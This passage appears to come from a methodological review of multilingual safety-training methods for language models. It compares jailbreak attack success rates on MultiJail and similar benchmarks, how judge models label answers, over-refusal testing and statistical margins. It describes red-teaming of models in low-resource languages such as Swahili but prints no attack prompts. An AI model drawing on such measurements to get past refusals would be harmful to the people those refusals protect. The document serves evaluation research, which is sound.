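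Users also mix languages, which none of these sets covers. Zhao and colleagues tested mixed-language prompts with CSRT, a set whose prompts each combine up to ten languages. MPO reduced the attack success rate on CSRT from 18.1% to 1.6% in Llama, but only from 34.6% to 26.4% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Prompts written for a community

Translated prompts reflect the concerns of the people who wrote the originals. For example, one Swahili prompt in Yang and colleagues' paper asks for an article claiming that the September 11 attacks were a hoax. A translated set is unlikely to include a rumour about a Kenyan election or an insult that only Swahili speakers would recognise.

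Some newer sets try to fill this gap. Miao and colleagues cite two from 2025, LinguaSafe and CultureGuard, to support the point that language and culture affect how people express and recognise harmful intent. Aziz and colleagues used another, IndoSafety. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 6% of its prompts.

That rate alone doesn't show that local content is the problem, because IndoSafety's prompts also differ from translated ones in topic and difficulty. Paired prompts are more informative, but results so far are mixed. Local names affected models' behaviour in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, while LoDNA's light rewriting barely changed the models' internal refusal signal.

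### Tests of what safety training damages

Three tests of general ability recur in these papers. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and OpenAI has published professional translations of it in 14 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Yoruba. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems with human translations in ten languages. In MT-Bench, a model gives open-ended answers over several turns, and a judge model scores them from 1 to 10. It is the only one of the three that directly tests how well a model writes.

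Even tests with the same name can differ. Bu and colleagues used a tenth of the translated MMLU, or 1,425 questions per language. Yang and colleagues made their own translations of MMLU and MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues report a multilingual MGSM average that covers only Chinese, Bengali and Swahili, although they describe it in the caption as an average over six languages.

Higher scores after safety training don't always mean greater ability. Llama's MGSM score in Swahili rose from 41% to 54% after MPO, but it rose about as much after supervised fine-tuning (to 54%) and ORPO (to 55%). The most likely cause is a change in how the model sets out its answers, as with the MMLU gains after LASA and the consistency loss.

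These tests are also useful for deciding which models can provide a meaningful safety test in a language. Zhao and colleagues' results for Swahili before any training were:

| Model | MMLU (%) | MGSM (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Attack success on MultiJail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 40.8 | 4.0 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 75.2 | 6.2 | 14.6 |

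Qwen2.5-7B can barely use Swahili. Its MMLU score in the language is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing, and it solves about one in sixteen mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues argue that the model understands low-resource languages adequately because it averages 43% on their MMLU translations in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, but an average can hide a very low score in one language. Yet both LASA and the consistency loss show their most dramatic results with Qwen in Swahili.

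Over-refusal gets much less attention than general ability:

| Method | Harmful prompts | General ability | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | MultiJail, AdvBench-x, CSRT | MMLU, MGSM, MT-Bench | Not tested |
| LASA | MultiJail, HarmBench | MMLU, MGSM, MT-Bench | Not tested |
| Consistency loss | PKU-SafeRLHF, MultiJail | MMLU | Not tested |
| Safety pathways | MultiJail, AdvBench-x | MMLU, MGSM | XSTest |
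| Sparse Weight Editing | StrongREJECT | MMLU, MGSM | Not tested |
| Conditional steering | PolyRefuse, IndoSafety | Global MMLU | Everyday instructions in each language |
| LSR-Anchoring | Own prompts | Change in predicted words | 50 harmless prompts per language, in some models |
| Training on templates | Own prompts in 60 languages | MMLU and GSM8K in English | Near-identical harmless prompts in up to 60 languages |

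No two of these methods were tested for over-refusal in the same way, so they can't be ranked by how many harmless requests they refuse. XSTest, the only established benchmark in the last column, was written in English. The percentages that Miao and colleagues report are consistent with a test of 250 harmless prompts. If that was the test size, refusals in Qwen3-8B rose from 4 to 14 after pathway training, slightly more than chance would explain. Refusals in Llama fell from 16 to 10, which could easily be chance.

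The matched prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues generated are the closest thing to a multilingual XSTest, but experts disagreed with about a third of their "harmless" labels.

### One model and one benchmark, with three results

The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, along with differences in how the three groups ran the test.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Bu and colleagues |
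|---|---|---|---|
| English, untrained | 12.7 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Chinese, untrained | 10.2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Korean, untrained | 15.9 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Arabic, untrained | 15.9 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Bengali, untrained | 73.0 | 27 | 33.0 |
| Swahili, untrained | 98.1 | 56 | 30.8 |
| Swahili, after MPO | 92.4 | 46 | 0.3 |
| Swahili in the MPO training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompts per language | 315 | About 100 | 315 |
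| Labels available to the judge | Safe, unsafe, irrelevant | Safe, unsafe | Safe, unsafe, invalid |
| Irrelevant answers | Successful attacks | Judge must choose | Apparently not attacks |

All three groups used GPT-4o as the judge and adapted the same evaluation procedure, which makes the results look more comparable than they are. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as a failure only if the model gave a meaningful refusal. They counted text unrelated to the prompt as unsafe, and they note that Qwen often wrote such text in Bengali and Swahili.

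Bu and colleagues don't explain how they count invalid answers. Their rates are all multiples of 1/315, so they kept every prompt in the total, and they apparently counted invalid answers as failed attacks. That would explain why their MPO model scored 0.3% here but gave safe answers to only 4% of the Swahili prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, since most of its Swahili was probably nonsense.

The counting rule alone could produce the gap between 98% and 31%. Suppose untrained Qwen gave much the same Swahili answers in both studies. Zhao and colleagues counted 309 successful attacks and Bu and colleagues counted 97. The model would then have given 97 harmful answers, 212 irrelevant ones and 6 refusals, and its attack success rate would depend on what happens to the 212:

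| Treatment of irrelevant answers | Calculation | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 309 / 315 | 98% |
| Failed attacks | 97 / 315 | 31% |
| Left out of the total | 97 / 103 | 94% |

The 56% that Yang and colleagues report also fits. Their judge had no label for irrelevant answers, so it labeled each one safe or unsafe. If it labeled about 37% of the irrelevant answers unsafe, the rate would be 56%.

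The results after MPO may also agree better than they seem to. If Bu and colleagues had counted nonsense as a successful attack, their MPO model's attack success rate in Swahili might have been above 90%, close to the 92.4% that Zhao and colleagues found. Both groups' models may have seldom given either harmful advice or a sensible refusal in Swahili.

The way irrelevant answers are counted can't explain all the differences in the rates. Such answers should be rare in English, yet the English rates range from 4% to 12.7%. One possible reason is that some answers discuss a harmful topic without refusing or giving dangerous help, and the judge labels these differently under different instructions. Llama in Swahili also goes against the pattern, because Zhao and colleagues had the stricter rule but found a lower rate than Yang and colleagues, 38% against 46%. With about 100 prompts in the second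 study, that difference could be chance.

The studies also average over different sets of languages. Swahili is one of six languages in Zhao and colleagues' MultiJail average and one of ten in Yang and colleagues'. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Qwen's average before training is 37.6% with Swahili and 25.5% without it.

### Methods that change when other researchers test them

The three models trained with MPO differ in more than the counting rule. Zhao and colleagues used 100 prompts with translations, while Bu and colleagues used 2,835. Yang and colleagues left Swahili out of training to test transfer, which MPO was not designed to provide.

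The anchor language can differ between models, and the choice affects the results. Qwen's developers trained it heavily on both English and Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues' main result for it uses the Chinese margin as the target. When they used the English margin, the average rate after training was 35.6% instead of 30.3%, and the Swahili rate was 98.7%, slightly higher than before training. Another group could follow the method's usual description, choose English and get a much weaker version for this model.

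Some reproduced methods perform suspiciously badly. When Bu and colleagues applied MPO to Qwen, its share of safe English answers on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 93% to 81%. They also reproduced SDRRL, which trains a model on its own answers in a well-resourced language together with translations. In Gemma, SDRRL raised attack success on MultiJail from 4% to 20% in the languages they classed as seen in training and from 4% to 29% in the others. In Qwen, it cut the English MMLU score from 76% to 32%. Zhao and colleagues, however, had found that SDRRL lowered attack success against Llama from 32% to 12%.

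Bu and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier methods may do worse with their data, but maintain that this doesn't affect the comparison. It does if the data suit one method and make another fail, because the comparison then shows which method works better with those data, not which works better when set up properly.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison includes two methods that align representations across languages. CLA makes the representations of translated sentences more alike, while LENS does this for the part that languages share and keeps the language-specific parts apart. Llama's average on MultiJail was 32% before training, 30% after CLA and 50% after LENS, so making representations more alike across languages doesn't guarantee safety. But both methods aim at general multilingual ability, so this is weak evidence against the consistency loss, which adds safety training.

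Copying results from another paper avoids a bad reproduction but creates a different problem. In their main comparison, Miao and colleagues almost certainly copied the rates for the untrained models and for ten training methods, including MPO, from Zhao and colleagues. The figures match to two decimal places in every language the studies share.

This probably explains why the rate for untrained Gemma changes between tables in the pathway study. In Bengali it is 20.3% in the main comparison, matching the older paper, but 13.0% in the test of languages left out of training. Pathway training lowered the rate to 4.1%, a drop of about sixteen points from the first figure and about nine from the second, which is still a large improvement. The copied rate for Gemma after MPO is 16.5%, so if it were comparable with the 13.0% figure, MPO would appear to have raised the rate.

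Simple errors in tables can also mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' detailed MMLU results, Gemma appears to lose 12 points in English and gain 14 in Japanese after supervised fine-tuning. The scores for most methods seem to be in the wrong columns, though this doesn't affect the averages. In two of Miao and colleagues' tables, untrained Qwen3-8B is safer on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x, while three other tables show the reverse. The first two tables give the same pair of figures, which may have been swapped.

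### How reliable the judges are

Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 200 of Llama's answers to MultiJail prompts. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 96.5% of the answers overall and on 80% of those in Swahili. The percentages for single languages are all multiples of five, which suggests that each language had 20 answers and that GPT-4o labeled 16 of the Swahili ones correctly. With so few answers, its true accuracy in Swahili could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

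Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge English translations of the answers, as Zhao and colleagues do. Accuracy was 95.5%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o no longer needs the translation step. Accuracy with and without translation differed by only two answers out of 200, too few to favor either approach. The small difference suggests that translation isn't the main reason the two groups got such different results.

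The effect of a judge's errors depends on their direction. Let t be the true share of harmful answers, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly calls unsafe. The measured rate is

q = t · (1 − m) + (1 − t) · f

and solving for the true rate gives

t = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

The table applies this to Qwen's measured Swahili rates before and after LASA, using invented error rates.

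| Judge's errors | True rate if 56% is measured | True rate if 13% is measured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 13% |
| Misses 30% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones | 78% | 12% |
| Misses 10% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 12% of safe ones | 56% | 1% |

LASA makes the model much safer in every row, but the remaining risk could be 1% or 13%. Researchers could settle this by checking more Swahili answers, including answers from the trained model, and reporting the two kinds of error separately. The trained model's answers need checking because short refusals are easier to label than rambling text, so a judge may be more accurate after training.

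Miao and colleagues ran a larger check, with people reviewing 1,000 answers across ten languages. They report an average agreement above 86% but no figure for each language. They also compared GPT-4o with Llama-Guard-3, an open moderation model:

| Language | Agreement between the two judges (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 97 |
| Italian | 94 |
| Chinese | 92 |
| Thai | 90 |
| Hungarian | 79 |
| Afrikaans | 79 |
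| Korean | 74 |
| Bengali | 67 |
| Nepali | 66 |
| Swahili | 65 |

When two judges disagree on whether an answer is safe, one of them must be wrong. The two judges here disagreed on 35% of Swahili answers, so their error rates add up to at least 35%, an average of at least 17.5% each. Llama-Guard-3 may make most of these errors. Miao and colleagues report that their method beats the untrained model under both judges, which supports the direction of the result but not its exact size.

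Some answers are hard for anyone to label. In one of the paper's Swahili examples, the untrained model says it has no information about committing a crime with a firearm, then offers to explain how to use one. The paper counts this as a successful attack, but a judge that gave more weight to the opening sentence could reasonably disagree.

For LASA, GPT-4o wrote the refusals used in training, translated the training data and also judged the results. It may be more likely to judge a model safe if that model has learned to refuse in GPT-4o's style. The competing methods were trained on the same refusals, so this would mostly affect the comparison with the untrained model.

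### How much of a difference could be chance

Even a perfect judge would leave sampling error, because a benchmark contains only some of the harmful prompts a model could receive. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

When attacks succeed on 13% of 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.13 · 0.87 / 100) ≈ 6.6 percentage points. LASA's true rate for Qwen in Swahili could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. The formula works poorly for rates near zero. If none of n attacks succeeds, the true rate is probably below 3/n.

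| Prompts | Margin at a measured rate of 13% | Upper limit if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.6 points | 3.0% |
| 180 | ±4.9 points | 1.7% |
| 315 | ±3.7 points | 1.0% |
| 520 | ±2.9 points | 0.6% |

For Qwen, LASA's advantage in Swahili is far larger than these margins. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the figures were 8% for LASA and 19% for KTO. If we treat these results as separate samples of 100, the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

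Comparing two methods on the same prompts can be more precise than comparing them on different prompts, because prompts that both methods handle alike don't help show which is better. Suppose method A fails on 16 of 100 prompts and method B fails on 14. If both fail on 12 of the same prompts, the comparison depends on only six, four where only A fails and two where only B fails. This calculation requires results for each prompt, which published averages don't include.

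Averaging over languages helps less than the number of answers suggests. Ten translations of 100 prompts produce 1,000 answers, but a prompt that gets past a model in Thai is more likely to do so in Korean. If ρ is the typical correlation between the results for two translations, m languages with n prompts each are worth about

n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent prompts. With an invented correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 answers are worth about 270. Llama's average on MultiJail was 1.7% after LASA and 3.4% after KTO. With 1,000 independent prompts for each method, that gap would be slightly more than chance would explain, but with 270 it would not be.

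These margins don't include variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues' results give a hint of its size, because they repeated LASA on Llama with training data from three translation systems. Average attack success was 1.7% with GPT-4o, 1.4% with NLLB and 1.9% with Google Translate, and in Swahili it was 8%, 5% and 9%, respectively. The figures are consistent with their conclusion that translation quality hardly matters, but samples of this size couldn't detect a modest effect.

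Choosing the best version of a model after training can also make results look better than they are. Yang and colleagues kept the version with the best balance of safety and general ability, and Miao and colleagues kept the version that performed best in periodic checks. If either group used the test prompts to choose, its published attack success rates will be somewhat too low.

### What the figures reveal about current models

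The studies of MPO, LASA, the consistency loss and safety pathways tested only open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Their results are evidence about the methods and don't show how well the current leading commercial models refuse in Swahili or Yoruba.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the developers of their three models treated the languages the study tried to make safer as outside the models' intended scope, and advised anyone deploying the models in those languages to do more safety work. The developers had therefore disclosed this gap in protection and had not promised to fill it. The high starting rates of attack success in those languages are still a risk, because nothing stops people from using the models in them.

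Neuwinger and colleagues found the gap in some newer models but not in others, so neither a model's release date nor its English results are enough to predict its safety in other languages. To show that a current model is safe in many languages, a developer would have to publish a rate for each language, because an average can hide failures like Apertus's in Yoruba.

### What a sound test of transfer would contain

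A convincing test would need several things that no single study of these methods has yet combined:

1. **A language left out at every stage.** Researchers would exclude it from the training prompts and answers, and also from the choice of layer, neurons, threshold and final model. The LASA study left Swahili out of training but may have used it to choose the layer.
2. **A model that can use the language.** Gemma in Swahili would be a better test than Qwen2.5-7B, as long as the model starts out unsafe enough to leave room for improvement.
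3. **Enough prompts.** Distinguishing a rate of 13% from one of 8% reliably takes about 600 prompts per language if each method gets a separate sample. Testing both methods on the same prompts can reduce that number.
4. **Harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.** Native speakers should write both kinds, with some that refer to local people and events.
5. **Separate counts for refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and nonsense.** Readers could then apply whichever counting rule they prefer. Researchers should also record whether a refusal is in the user's language.
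6. **A check of the judge in each language.** With 200 answers, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of about 5.5 points, compared with about 17 for the 20 Swahili answers in the LASA study.
7. **Fresh runs of the competing methods.** These should include ordinary safety training on translated answers, with several training runs for each method.
8. **A writing test in the language.** Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model has started answering in English or lost its fluency.

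Testing one language with prompts written by its speakers would take roughly 600 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones. That is few compared with the 174,000 or so variants that Neuwinger and colleagues generated for their evaluation. The main difficulty is finding and paying enough speakers of languages such as Hausa or Bashkir to write the prompts and check the answers.
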